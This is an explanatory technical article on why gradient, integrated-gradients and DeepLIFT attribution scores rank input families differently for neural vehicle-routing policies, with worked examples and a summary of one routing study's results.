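# Why gradient, integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT attributions disagree about which inputs drive a learned decision policy

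## Decision policies, input families and attribution scores

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining what a trained neural network computes. Given an input and one number the network outputs for it, an attribution method assigns each component of the input a score to measure how much it mattered. Three widely used methods are the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They can disagree about which components mattered most, even on the same network and input.

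A decision policy is a trained network that, at each step, scores the possible actions in the current situation and picks one. Policies that plan delivery routes are a convenient example for studying the disagreement between attribution methods, because their inputs fall into groups that a human planner would recognise.

### One van and four customers

In a vehicle routing problem, vehicles leave a depot, serve every customer exactly once and return, while keeping the total travel cost low. Each customer has a demand, and the total demand on a route must not exceed the vehicle's capacity. Many customers also have a time window in which service must begin, so a driver who arrives early has to wait and one who arrives after the window closes violates the constraint. The framework *RouteFinder* (2024) handles 48 variants of the problem, built from these constraints and a few others, such as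 limits on route length. Finding the best routes is NP-hard, which in practice makes exact search infeasible on large instances, so planners rely on methods that find good routes quickly. Learned policies are a fairly recent method of this kind.

Take one van with room for ten crates. It has delivered six, so four are left on board, and the time is 10:00. Four customers are still waiting:

| Customer | Crates ordered | Drive from here | Window | Feasible now? |
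|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 min | 10:00–11:00 | yes |
| B | 2 | 25 min | 10:15–10:45 | yes |
| C | 5 | 5 min | 09:00–12:00 | no, only 4 crates left |
| D | 1 | 40 min | 09:30–10:30 | no, arrival at 10:40 |

The van could also return to the depot, ending the route and leaving the remaining customers to another vehicle. The table omits that option to keep the arithmetic short.

### How the policy picks the next stop

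*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced a two-part design that builds a route one customer at a time. Later routing networks have largely kept this design.

The encoder runs once, before the van moves. It turns each customer's raw numbers into a vector and passes the vectors through several attention layers, which update each vector with information from all the others. A's final vector therefore depends on where B is and how much C ordered.

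The decoder runs once per decision. It combines the vector of the customer the van has just served with the running state, which is the set of quantities that change as decisions are made. In *RouteFinder* these include the available load, the current time and the distance travelled so far. The decoder then compares the result with each customer's vector to produce one logit per customer, the raw score the policy gives an action before the scores become probabilities. The customers' data therefore pass through the whole encoder before they affect a decision, while the running state enters only at the decoder.

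A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $u_a$ is the logit of action $a$, its probability is

$$p_a = \frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_b e^{u_b}},$$

where the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the decoder gives A a logit of 2.0, B 1.0, C 1.5 and D −0.5. Softmax over all four gives A a probability of 0.49, B 0.18, C 0.29 and D 0.04. Only the differences between logits count here, since adding the same amount to all four would leave every probability where it was. During training the policy typically samples from these probabilities, so that it tries different routes. In use it can simply take the most probable action, as *RouteFinder* does.

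The policy could still choose C, which the van cannot serve. An action mask prevents this by removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The mask allows a customer only if the van has not already visited them, the order fits the crates left on board, the van would arrive before the window closes, and it could still get back to the depot in time. C fails on load and D on time. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual implementation, which replaces the logit of a forbidden action with a huge negative number such as −10<sup>8</sup>, making its probability practically zero. The probabilities of the remaining actions then rise to 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

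The margin is the logit of the chosen action minus the logit of the best feasible alternative. Here it is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. C has a higher logit than B but is excluded because it is infeasible. A larger margin means a clearer preference for the chosen action, and near zero the two actions are almost tied.

Many decoders also apply a mask earlier, inside the attention step that summarises the situation before the final comparison. *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a mask that hides every infeasible customer at that step with one that hides only the customers already visited. The stricter mask removes C from the decoder's calculation. But the encoder has already used C's order to compute the vectors of A and B, so C may still receive a non-zero attribution for the choice between A and B, even though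 the van cannot visit it.

### Two regimes

A regime is the set of conditions under which a policy trains and chooses actions. Two of them matter for what follows.

A hard mask makes infeasible choices impossible. At 10:00 it removes C and D, in both training and use, so the policy compares only A with B. Huang and Ontañón work through an example with four actions and show that masking one of them also sets the training signal for its logit to zero. The policy therefore never gets direct feedback on how bad it would be to drive to C with four crates on board. The logit the network computes for C in that situation is a by-product of what it learned from other decisions.

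Under a recourse regime, the mask removes only customers the van has already visited. (In operations research, recourse is the corrective action taken after a plan fails, such as an extra trip to the depot to reload.) During training, the policy may send the van to C or D, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. For example, *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the penalty for a late arrival as the arrival time minus the end of the window, which would be ten minutes for D. Training minimises the sum of the route length and these penalties. The policy has to learn from the penalties that an order of five crates is a problem for a van carrying four, and there is no guarantee that it always will.

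Hard masks can guarantee feasibility, but they have drawbacks. A stop that is legal now can make a later customer unreachable, and Bi and colleagues point out that for some problems with time windows, computing a mask that accounts for this is NP-hard. Even a mask that is easy to compute can be too strict. On a variant that combines capacity, return shipments, route duration and time windows, they found that such a mask filtered out more than 60% of the customers, which left the policy little room to explore during training.

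Training under the two regimes produces two networks with different weights, even if the architecture is identical, so any comparison of the regimes compares at least two trained policies.

### From scores to families

A routing policy has a lot of inputs. *RouteFinder* supplies seven numbers for each customer, so an instance with 50 customers has 350 of them before anyone counts the depot or the running state. A list of 350 scores is no use to a planner. The remedy is to sort the inputs into input families, groups that each belong to one practical concern:

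- **Demand and capacity:** the crates each customer ordered and the room in the van.
- **Geometry:** the positions of the customers and the depot.
- **Time windows:** when each window opens and closes, together with how long unloading takes.
- **Running state:** the crates left on board, the current time and the distance driven so far.

The borders involve some judgement. The crates left on board could just as well count as capacity.

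An attribution is a number that measures how much an input mattered to one output of the network. If the output is the van's margin of 1.0, the closing time of B's window might have an attribution of +0.3. Attributions often need a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define them relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the method is measuring. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. For the van, a baseline might be an instance in which every customer has an average order, position and window.

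Some methods satisfy completeness, which means that their attributions add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. If the margin is 1.0 for the van's actual situation and 0.2 for the baseline, the attributions must add up to 0.8. Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide this total differently among the inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the output would change if somebody intervened on a feature. A dispatcher cannot tell from a score of +0.3 on B's closing time what the policy would do if B agreed to a later slot, and would have to change the slot and run the policy again to find out.

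A family share is a family's summed absolute attribution divided by the total over all families. Taking absolute values keeps scores such as +0.3 and −0.3 from cancelling. If the absolute scores of the demand and capacity inputs sum to 0.9, and those of all inputs sum to 2.0, the family's share is 45%. A method's family ranking orders the families by share. Unlike raw scores, shares put every method on a common scale. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation tools, and 24 said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

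The regime effect is the change in a family's share from one regime to the other, measured with the same method in both. The invented figures below show the shares that two methods, P and Q, might give for policies trained under each regime, averaged over many decisions.

| Family | P, hard mask | P, recourse | Q, hard mask | Q, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and capacity | 45% | 38% | 10% | 8% |
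| Geometry | 30% | 28% | 25% | 20% |
| Time windows | 15% | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| Running state | 10% | 9% | 15% | 14% |

P ranks demand and capacity first among the input families under both regimes, while Q ranks time windows first. However, the two methods nearly agree on the regime effect on time windows, which is +10 points with P and +8 points with Q.

### Who needs the answer

A dispatcher who sees the van drive past C, five minutes away, will want to know why. If the reason is capacity, the remedy is to load more crates or send a bigger van. If the reason is time windows, the remedy is to renegotiate the slots with customers. P and Q would therefore lead the dispatcher to different remedies. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), a study of routing policies in which the three methods rank different families first, lists four things dispatchers need from such systems: to diagnose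 strange routes, to check them against business rules, to be able to accept the recommendations, and to compare solvers.

An auditor is more likely to care about the comparison. A company that moves from hard masks to a recourse regime gives up a guarantee of feasibility. Because no mask enforces time windows any longer, the company may want evidence that the new policy itself responds to them, and a regime effect looks like such evidence.

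People who face such conflicts have little guidance for resolving them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate online study with 24 participants, 86% of the responses were from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to resolve the disagreement. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so the figures may not apply to logistics, though there is no obvious reason why dispatchers would be better equipped.

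The first question is why the methods rank the input families differently for the same policy and the same inputs. The second is whether a regime effect can be trusted when the methods agree on it but disagree on the rankings. Two methods that contradict each other about every policy might still both detect a real difference between policies, just as two badly calibrated scales can both show that a parcel has gained weight. They might also share a flaw that biases both in the same direction.

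## How the three methods compute their scores

The function $F$ turns the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into the output of interest, such as the logit of customer A. The gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differ in where they measure the slope of $F$ and whether they account for the size of each input.

One neuron is enough to show most of this. Customer D is 40 minutes away and the window closes in 30, so the van would arrive ten minutes late. A network could compute this delay with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

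$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 30),$$

where $x$ is the length of the drive in minutes. The −30 is a bias, a constant that a neuron adds whatever its inputs are.

### The plain gradient

The gradient score of an input is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input, taken at the actual input:

$$\text{Grad}_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For the delay neuron it is 1, because each extra minute of driving makes the van one minute later. If the drive took 25 minutes, the derivative would be 0, because the van would still be on time if the drive took a minute more or less.

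Computing the scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the network from inputs to output. The backward pass works from the output back to the inputs, multiplying the local derivatives along each path and adding the products where paths meet. This single backward pass yields the scores of all the inputs, so an instance with 350 customer inputs needs no more passes than one with seven.

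The plain gradient method uses the derivative alone as the score. It is easily confused with gradient × input, a separate method that multiplies the derivative by the input. For the delay neuron, the gradient score is 1 and the gradient × input score is 40. Captum, the open-source library that Afifi used for the routing policies, offers both methods. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* lists the plain gradient as "Saliency", with the option of taking absolute values, and the product as "Input X Gradient". Afifi's formula for explaining the margin uses the derivative alone.

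*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this multiplication can matter even in a simple linear model. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, $105,000 against $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives local attributions, because they describe the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, and the contributions global attributions, because they describe an input's effect relative to a baseline. Both rankings are correct. A dispatcher needs the local one to find which small change would most affect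 the policy's preference, and the global one to find what produced that preference.

The same contrast appears in trained networks. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from the formula $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise and trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples. The gradient was close to 1 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$, whatever values these inputs had. That is the right slope, but it doesn't show that $X_2$, which averages 2, typically adds more to the prediction than $X_1$, which averages 0. Koenen and Wright conclude that plain gradients are unsuitable for measuring individual effects on a prediction. They trace much of the disagreement between methods to differences in what the methods measure, and not mainly to some explanations being worse than others.

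### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures the slope at many points instead of one. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, and the method draws a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. An input's score is its distance from the baseline times the average derivative along that line. Sundararajan and colleagues write it as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

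Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. All the inputs move together, so when $\alpha$ is 0.5, each is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value.

With a drive of zero minutes as the baseline for the delay neuron, the derivative along the line from 0 to 40 minutes is 0 for the first 30 minutes and 1 for the last 10. Its average is 0.25, so the drive's score is 40 × 0.25 = 10. This equals the delay because the delay at the baseline is zero.

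The scores always add up in this way, and the reason is short. As $\alpha$ increases, each input changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the integrated-gradients scores on the right. This equality is called completeness, and it holds for any continuous network that is differentiable almost everywhere, including ReLU networks.

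Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. With ten points, at 4, 8, 12 minutes and so on up to 40, the delay neuron has a derivative of 1 at three of them, which gives a score of 12 instead of 10. With twenty points the score is exactly 10. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The user can check the result using completeness, and should add more points if the scores do not add up to roughly the difference in output.

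Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, which documents the versions of these methods that score hidden layers, gives a default of 50 steps and uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a more accurate summation rule that spaces and weights the points unevenly. Explaining 50 decisions, the minimum for a route with 50 customers, takes 2,500 backward passes at 50 steps each, compared with 50 for the plain gradient. The encoder, which normally runs once per instance, also has to run again at every point, because each point is an instance with slightly different orders, positions and windows. The points are independent, so a computer can process many of them in parallel.

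The straight line is one of many possible paths, and the choice of path affects the scores. Suppose the output is the product $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). Along the straight line, each input gets a score of 0.5. If the path instead raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$, the output stays at zero while $x_1$ rises, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that guarantees symmetry, which means that two inputs get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same actual value and the same baseline value.

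The original paper also made a broader claim, that path-based methods are the only ones to satisfy a certain set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacements, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. One of them assumes completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores), dummy (an input that never affects the output scores zero) and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. There is therefore still a mathematical case for integrated gradients, but it depends on accepting the axioms used in these proofs.

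### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the actual input with a baseline, but it does without the intermediate points. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace the derivative at each neuron with a ratio of two finite changes, which they call a multiplier. If a neuron's input is $z$ in the actual situation and $z'$ at the baseline, and $f$ is the function the neuron applies, then the multiplier is

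$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}.$$

This is the Rescale rule, which applies to functions with one input, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. If $z$ and $z'$ are almost equal, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so the method uses the ordinary derivative, which the ratio approaches as $z$ approaches $z'$.

For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier of each input is simply its weight $w_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both situations, so it drops out of the difference and never receives a score. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives: multiply along each path and add up over the paths. For an input $x_i$, a layer of neurons $y_j$ and an output $t$,

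$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

The whole computation has four steps.

1. Run the network on the baseline and store what every neuron receives and outputs.
2. Do the same for the actual input.
3. Go backwards from the output to the inputs once, combining multipliers instead of derivatives.
4. Multiply each input's final multiplier by its distance from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$.

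For the delay neuron, $x - 30$ rises from −30 at the baseline to 10 in the actual situation, a change of 40, while the output rises from 0 to 10. The multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25, and the score is 40 × 0.25 = 10, the same as with integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar neuron, with a bias of −10, to argue against gradient × input. As the input crosses the threshold, its gradient × input score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, and the bias gets a score of −10 to compensate. The Rescale score instead grows smoothly from zero.

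DeepLIFT's backward pass takes about as much compute as the gradient's, but DeepLIFT also needs one extra forward pass for the baseline. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the compute for both methods as proportional to the number of examples, and for integrated gradients as proportional to the number of examples times the number of steps.

The price of this economy is that the scores depend on how the network is wired. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still receive different DeepLIFT scores, a defect that Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with a pair of small networks. The following two functions, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of $a = 3$, $b = 1$, show the same thing:

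$$F_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big), \qquad F_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big).$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are equal everywhere, and both output 1 here. In $F_1$, the outer ReLU receives −1 at the baseline and 1 in the actual situation, so its DeepLIFT multiplier is 0.5, and the scores of $a$ and $b$ are 1.5 and −0.5. In $F_2$, the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1 and has a multiplier of 1, while the inner one has a multiplier of 2/3, so the scores are 2 and −1. Each pair adds up to 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only derivatives of the overall function, which are the same however the function is built.

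Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases in which positive and negative contributions cancel inside a neuron. A van with four crates on board can hand over at most four to customer C, who ordered five. The number it can deliver is the smaller of the two, which a network can compute as

$$\min(\text{load}, \text{order}) = \text{load} - \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{load} - \text{order}).$$

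With a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives the load a score of 4 and the order a score of 0. The load contributes +4 to the ReLU's input and the order contributes −5, and RevealCancel averages the effect of each contribution with the other absent and with the other present. The load raises the ReLU's output by 4 when the order is absent and by 0 when it is present, an average change of 2. The order lowers the output by 0 when the load is absent and by 4 when it is present, an average change of −2. The final scores are 2 for the load and 2 for the order.

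Like Rescale, integrated gradients gives all the credit here to the smaller number. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other, which seems fair. One more crate on board would help and one more crate ordered would not, but without an order there would be nothing to deliver.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested Rescale and RevealCancel on handwritten digits. They ranked pixels by score and erased up to 20% of each image to turn one digit into another, and Rescale did worse. On simulated DNA sequences, they got the cleanest results by using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel only in the last hidden layer. Captum supports only Rescale, so the DeepLIFT scores in Afifi's study are presumably Rescale scores.

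### Three inputs and three different winners

Suppose a network computes the score of some action as

$$u = 4d + 0.5w + r \times r,$$

where $d$ is the customer's order as a fraction of the van's capacity, $w$ is the time until the window closes in hours, and $r$ is the time the van has been on the road in hours. Each input stands for one input family: demand and capacity, time windows and running state. The formula is artificial. It serves to show how the three methods can come apart and does not come from a trained policy.

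An order of two crates in a van that holds ten gives $d = 0.2$. With $w = 3$ and $r = 1$, the score is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.3. The baseline sets all three inputs to zero, which makes the score zero.

The gradient scores for demand and the time window are their coefficients, 4 and 0.5. The running state's score is 2, because the derivative of $r \times r$ is $2r$.

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by an average derivative. The score is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for demand and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the time window. For the running state, the derivative $2r$ rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so its average is 1 and the score is 1 × 1 = 1.0. The total is 3.3, as completeness requires.

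DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients on the two linear terms, 0.8 and 1.5, but not on the product. The Rescale rule doesn't cover the product, because the rule applies to functions with one input and a multiplication has two. Captum replaces derivatives with multipliers only for a small set of nonlinear functions, so the product keeps its ordinary derivative. The derivative with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 here. Since $r$ enters twice, the two paths add up to 2, and the score is 1 × 2 = 2.0. The three scores sum to 4.3, but the output changed by only 3.3. Completeness fails whenever DeepLIFT treats a product in this way.

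| Input | Gradient | Share | Integrated gradients | Share | DeepLIFT | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, $d$ | **4.0** | 61.5% | 0.8 | 24.2% | 0.8 | 18.6% |
| Time window, $w$ | 0.5 | 7.7% | **1.5** | 45.5% | 1.5 | 34.9% |
| Running state, $r$ | 2.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 | 30.3% | **2.0** | 46.5% |
| Sum | 6.5 | 100% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |

The arithmetic is correct in all three columns, but demand ranks highest with the gradient, the time window with integrated gradients, and the running state with DeepLIFT.

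The scores differ for two reasons. The first is multiplication by the distance from the baseline, which is the only difference between the gradient and DeepLIFT columns. It moves demand from first place to last because $d$ has a steep slope but a small value. (That value depends on the units, so a choice such as hours or minutes can change the gradient's ranking.) The second is the point at which each method measures the slope of the product. DeepLIFT uses the slope at the actual input, where it is steepest, while integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole line. This difference alone halves the running state's score and puts the time window first. If integrated gradients used only a single point at the end of the line, it would overstate the running state's score as much as DeepLIFT does. With twenty evenly spaced points, the score would be 1.05.

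DeepLIFT's ranking here also depends on how the network is wired, even when the function stays the same. A network could compute $r^2$ in a single squaring unit instead of multiplying $r$ by itself. If the software then applied the Rescale rule to that unit, the multiplier would be (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 and the running state would score 1.0. DeepLIFT would then match the integrated-gradients column exactly and rank a different input first.

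### When the methods must coincide

If the output is a linear function of the inputs, $F(x) = b + \sum_i a_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $a_i$ everywhere. Its average along any line is also $a_i$, and so is the multiplier that DeepLIFT computes. Both methods therefore give

$$a_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

the derivative times the distance from the baseline. The plain gradient gives $a_i$ alone. It is guaranteed to produce the same ranking only if every input is equally far from its baseline value, as the two investments show. A ReLU network behaves like a linear model for this purpose whenever every ReLU that is active at the baseline is also active at the actual input, and every inactive one stays inactive.

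The other case concerns ReLU networks without any biases. Ancona and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT under the Rescale rule then equals gradient × input. An input of zeros produces zeros in every neuron of such a network, so the multiplier of a ReLU is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0}{z - 0},$$

which is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Those are exactly the derivatives of the ReLU. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales every neuron by the same number. No ReLU switches on or off along the line from zero to the actual input, and the derivative stays constant.

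Both conditions are necessary. The delay neuron has a zero baseline but also has a bias, so DeepLIFT gives 10 while gradient × input gives 40. The result does not cover the plain gradient, which still differs from the other two by a factor of $x_i$ for each input. A proof that "the gradient" and DeepLIFT are equivalent therefore does not imply that all three methods will agree on a routing policy.

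Outside these cases, a list of scores cannot always match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) again. Setting $x_1$ to zero, $x_2$ to zero, or both to zero lowers the output by 1 each time. Scores of 1 and 1 would match the first two effects but add up to 2, so no pair of scores matches all three. Ancona and colleagues prove that the global methods they study match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs if and only if the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, each method fails to match some of these effects, and different methods can miss different ones.

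How much the methods' scores differ in practice depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on networks that classify images and film reviews. They set random groups of inputs to zero and correlated the change in output with each group's summed scores. On a very shallow, almost linear text network, the global methods were equivalent. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also stayed close on most of the deeper networks, so Ancona and colleagues recommended DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that the two converge as the input gets closer to the baseline.

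The exception was a recurrent network for film reviews, whose gates multiply activations together. On that network, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and, according to Ancona and colleagues, failed to produce meaningful results. Routing policies are more like this network than the image classifiers, because the attention layers in their encoders and decoders also multiply activations together.

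## A routing study in which the methods named different families

In July 2026, Afifi applied the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to six trained routing policies. Each method ranked a different input family first on the policies with an attention encoder. On the policies with a graph encoder, the gradient and integrated gradients agreed, but DeepLIFT differed.

### Six policies for the same problems

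Each instance has 50 customers and can combine several constraints: capacity, time windows, return shipments, a limit on route length, and open routes, which end at the last customer instead of the depot. The same policy has to handle every combination.

The six policies pair three encoders with two decoders. The attention encoder follows the design of Kool and colleagues and is the reference. The graph encoder treats the depot and customers as nodes of a graph and passes information along its edges. The third is a graph encoder with a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each input through only some of its subnetworks.

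The two decoders correspond to the hard-mask and recourse regimes. The recourse decoder receives the remaining capacity, time slack and recourse cost at each step. Afifi mentions these inputs only for the recourse decoder.

Each combination of encoder, decoder and attribution method ran in Captum with three random seeds over 128 instances.

The policies performed well across 16 variants of the problem. The hard-mask policies' routes cost on average 1.39% to 1.82% more than the best known solutions, compared with 1.94% for OR-Tools, a conventional solver. The recourse policies' routes cost 2.78% to 2.91% more, so learning the constraints from penalties added roughly one percentage point to the gap.

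### From node scores to family shares

At each step, an attribution method gives a score $g_{i,f}$ to every feature $f$ of every node $i$. Afifi takes the absolute values, averages them over the $N$ nodes, and then sums over the features in each family:

$$s_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |g_{i,f}|, \qquad s_{\text{fam}} = \sum_{f \in \text{fam}} s_f.$$

Dividing $s_{\text{fam}}$ by the total over all families gives the family share.

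Suppose the demand scores for four customers are +0.6, −0.2, 0 and 0, which average 0.2 in absolute value. If opening time, closing time and unloading time, averaged in the same way, score 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, the time-window family totals 0.25. With no other inputs, time windows would get 56% of the total and demand 44%, although each time feature scores lower than demand.

This calculation drops the signs, so a family's share does not show whether the family pushed the policy towards the chosen customer or away from it. It also averages over nodes, so the share does not show whether the family's score comes from one customer or from all fifty.

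Afifi uses four families: capacity and demand, geometry, time windows, and "other", which contains the running state and features about the route and the recourse.

### The family that each method ranks first

Afifi gives approximate shares for some of the leading families and no figure for the rest:

| Encoder | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Capacity and demand, about 60% | Time windows, over 40% | Other |
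| Graph | Geometry | Geometry, over 50% | Other |
| Graph with mixture of experts | Geometry | Geometry, over 50% | Other |

The disagreement depends on the policy. For the attention policy, each of the three methods ranks a different family of inputs highest. For both graph policies, the gradient and integrated gradients rank geometry highest. DeepLIFT assigns its largest share to "other", especially under the recourse regime.

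The families that the three methods rank first for the attention encoder match the variables they rank first in the artificial formula $4d + 0.5w + r \times r$. Many combinations of slopes, input sizes and nonlinearities could produce this pattern, so the match is not evidence that the causes are the same.

The shares also don't explain why the encoder changes the ranking. Afifi separately examined the vectors that the encoders produce. In the graph encoders, the direction along which these vectors vary most has a correlation of about 0.98 with time windows. Yet the gradient and integrated gradients rank geometry first for the same policies. These results are compatible because an encoder can represent a constraint clearly without the decoder relying on it much.

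All three methods give "other" a larger share under recourse than under hard masks. The increase is about 7 to 11 points with the gradient and integrated gradients, and about 20 points with DeepLIFT. Afifi concludes that the recourse decoder relies less on the raw inputs and more on the running state, and that the methods agree on this regime effect but disagree on the family ranking.

The methods agree on the direction, but DeepLIFT's effect is about two to three times as large. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other three families must together lose what "other" gains. Afifi does not report how that loss divides among them. Part of the gain could come from the extra inputs to the recourse decoder rather than from what the policy learned.

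### Deleting customers, randomising weights and retraining

Afifi ran several checks on the explanations, and the table gives the gradient method's results for two of them. The deletion columns show what happened after Afifi perturbed the node with the highest score, and the last column shows how often policies trained with different seeds had the same dominant family.

| Policy | Decisions changed by deletion | Drop in log-probability | Same dominant family |
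|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, hard mask | 47.1% | 6.37 | 98.5% |
| Attention, recourse | 47.4% | 6.00 | 94.8% |
| Graph, hard mask | 46.8% | 7.28 | 80.8% |
| Graph, recourse | 51.8% | 8.01 | 62.7% |
| Graph with experts, hard mask | 46.3% | 7.15 | 89.4% |
| Graph with experts, recourse | 48.7% | 7.41 | 63.1% |

Perturbing a single node changed the decision about half the time. A drop of 6 in log-probability means the original action became about 400 times less likely, so the highlighted nodes matter to the policy.

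Perturbing more nodes had little additional effect. With the top five perturbed, the policies changed between 47% and 56% of their decisions. The average drop in log-probability was smaller for the top three nodes (3.62 to 5.40) than for the top one, and Afifi does not explain why.

The choice of method made almost no difference to these results. Averaged over the six policies, the three methods differed by at most 0.02 in the fraction of decisions changed by the top node, and by at most 0.20 in the drop in log-probability for the top three. Afifi concludes that the methods are equally faithful even though they highlight different families. However, the test perturbs whole nodes, so it gives evidence about which customers mattered but little about whether their orders or time windows did.

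Afifi also compared each trained policy with a copy that had random weights. If deletion affected both equally, the scores would reflect the architecture rather than what the policy had learned. With the attention encoder, deleting the top node changed 47% of the trained policy's decisions and 27% of the random copy's, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was about 4.2 for the graph encoder and 3.5 for the version with experts. Afifi infers that part of the attention encoder's attribution pattern comes from its architecture.

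The drop in log-probability separates the trained and random policies much more sharply. For the attention encoder, it was 6.18 with trained weights and 0.01 with random ones. The random policy probably rates many actions almost equally, so a tiny disturbance can change its choice. The published comparison covers only the gradient, so it cannot show whether integrated gradients or DeepLIFT depends more on the architecture.

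Retraining policies with different seeds gives a sense of how much of the disagreement could be noise. Afifi compared four seeds per policy, or six pairs, although the protocol description mentions three seeds. Policies that differed only in their seed agreed on the top node about half the time. They agreed on the dominant family much more often, except for the graph policies under recourse, where the same attribution method found different dominant families in more than a third of the comparisons.

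On the attention policies, by contrast, the gradient selected the same family in at least 94% of the comparisons, so its selection of capacity and demand is not an accident of one training run. Afifi reports family agreement between 0.63 and 0.85 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but does not break it down by policy.

Afifi treats the disagreement over families as a reason to judge explanations on several criteria, not as a flaw in any one method. That is reasonable, but criteria on which the methods tie don't help a dispatcher choose between loading more crates and renegotiating time slots.

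### Small changes that alter a decision

The study also includes a search for small changes to an instance that would lead to a different decision. It considers seven kinds of relaxation, such as a later closing time, a smaller order or a larger vehicle. For each candidate input $x_c$, it estimates the necessary change from the margin $\Delta$ and its derivative:

$$\delta_c = \frac{\Delta}{|\partial \Delta / \partial x_c|}.$$

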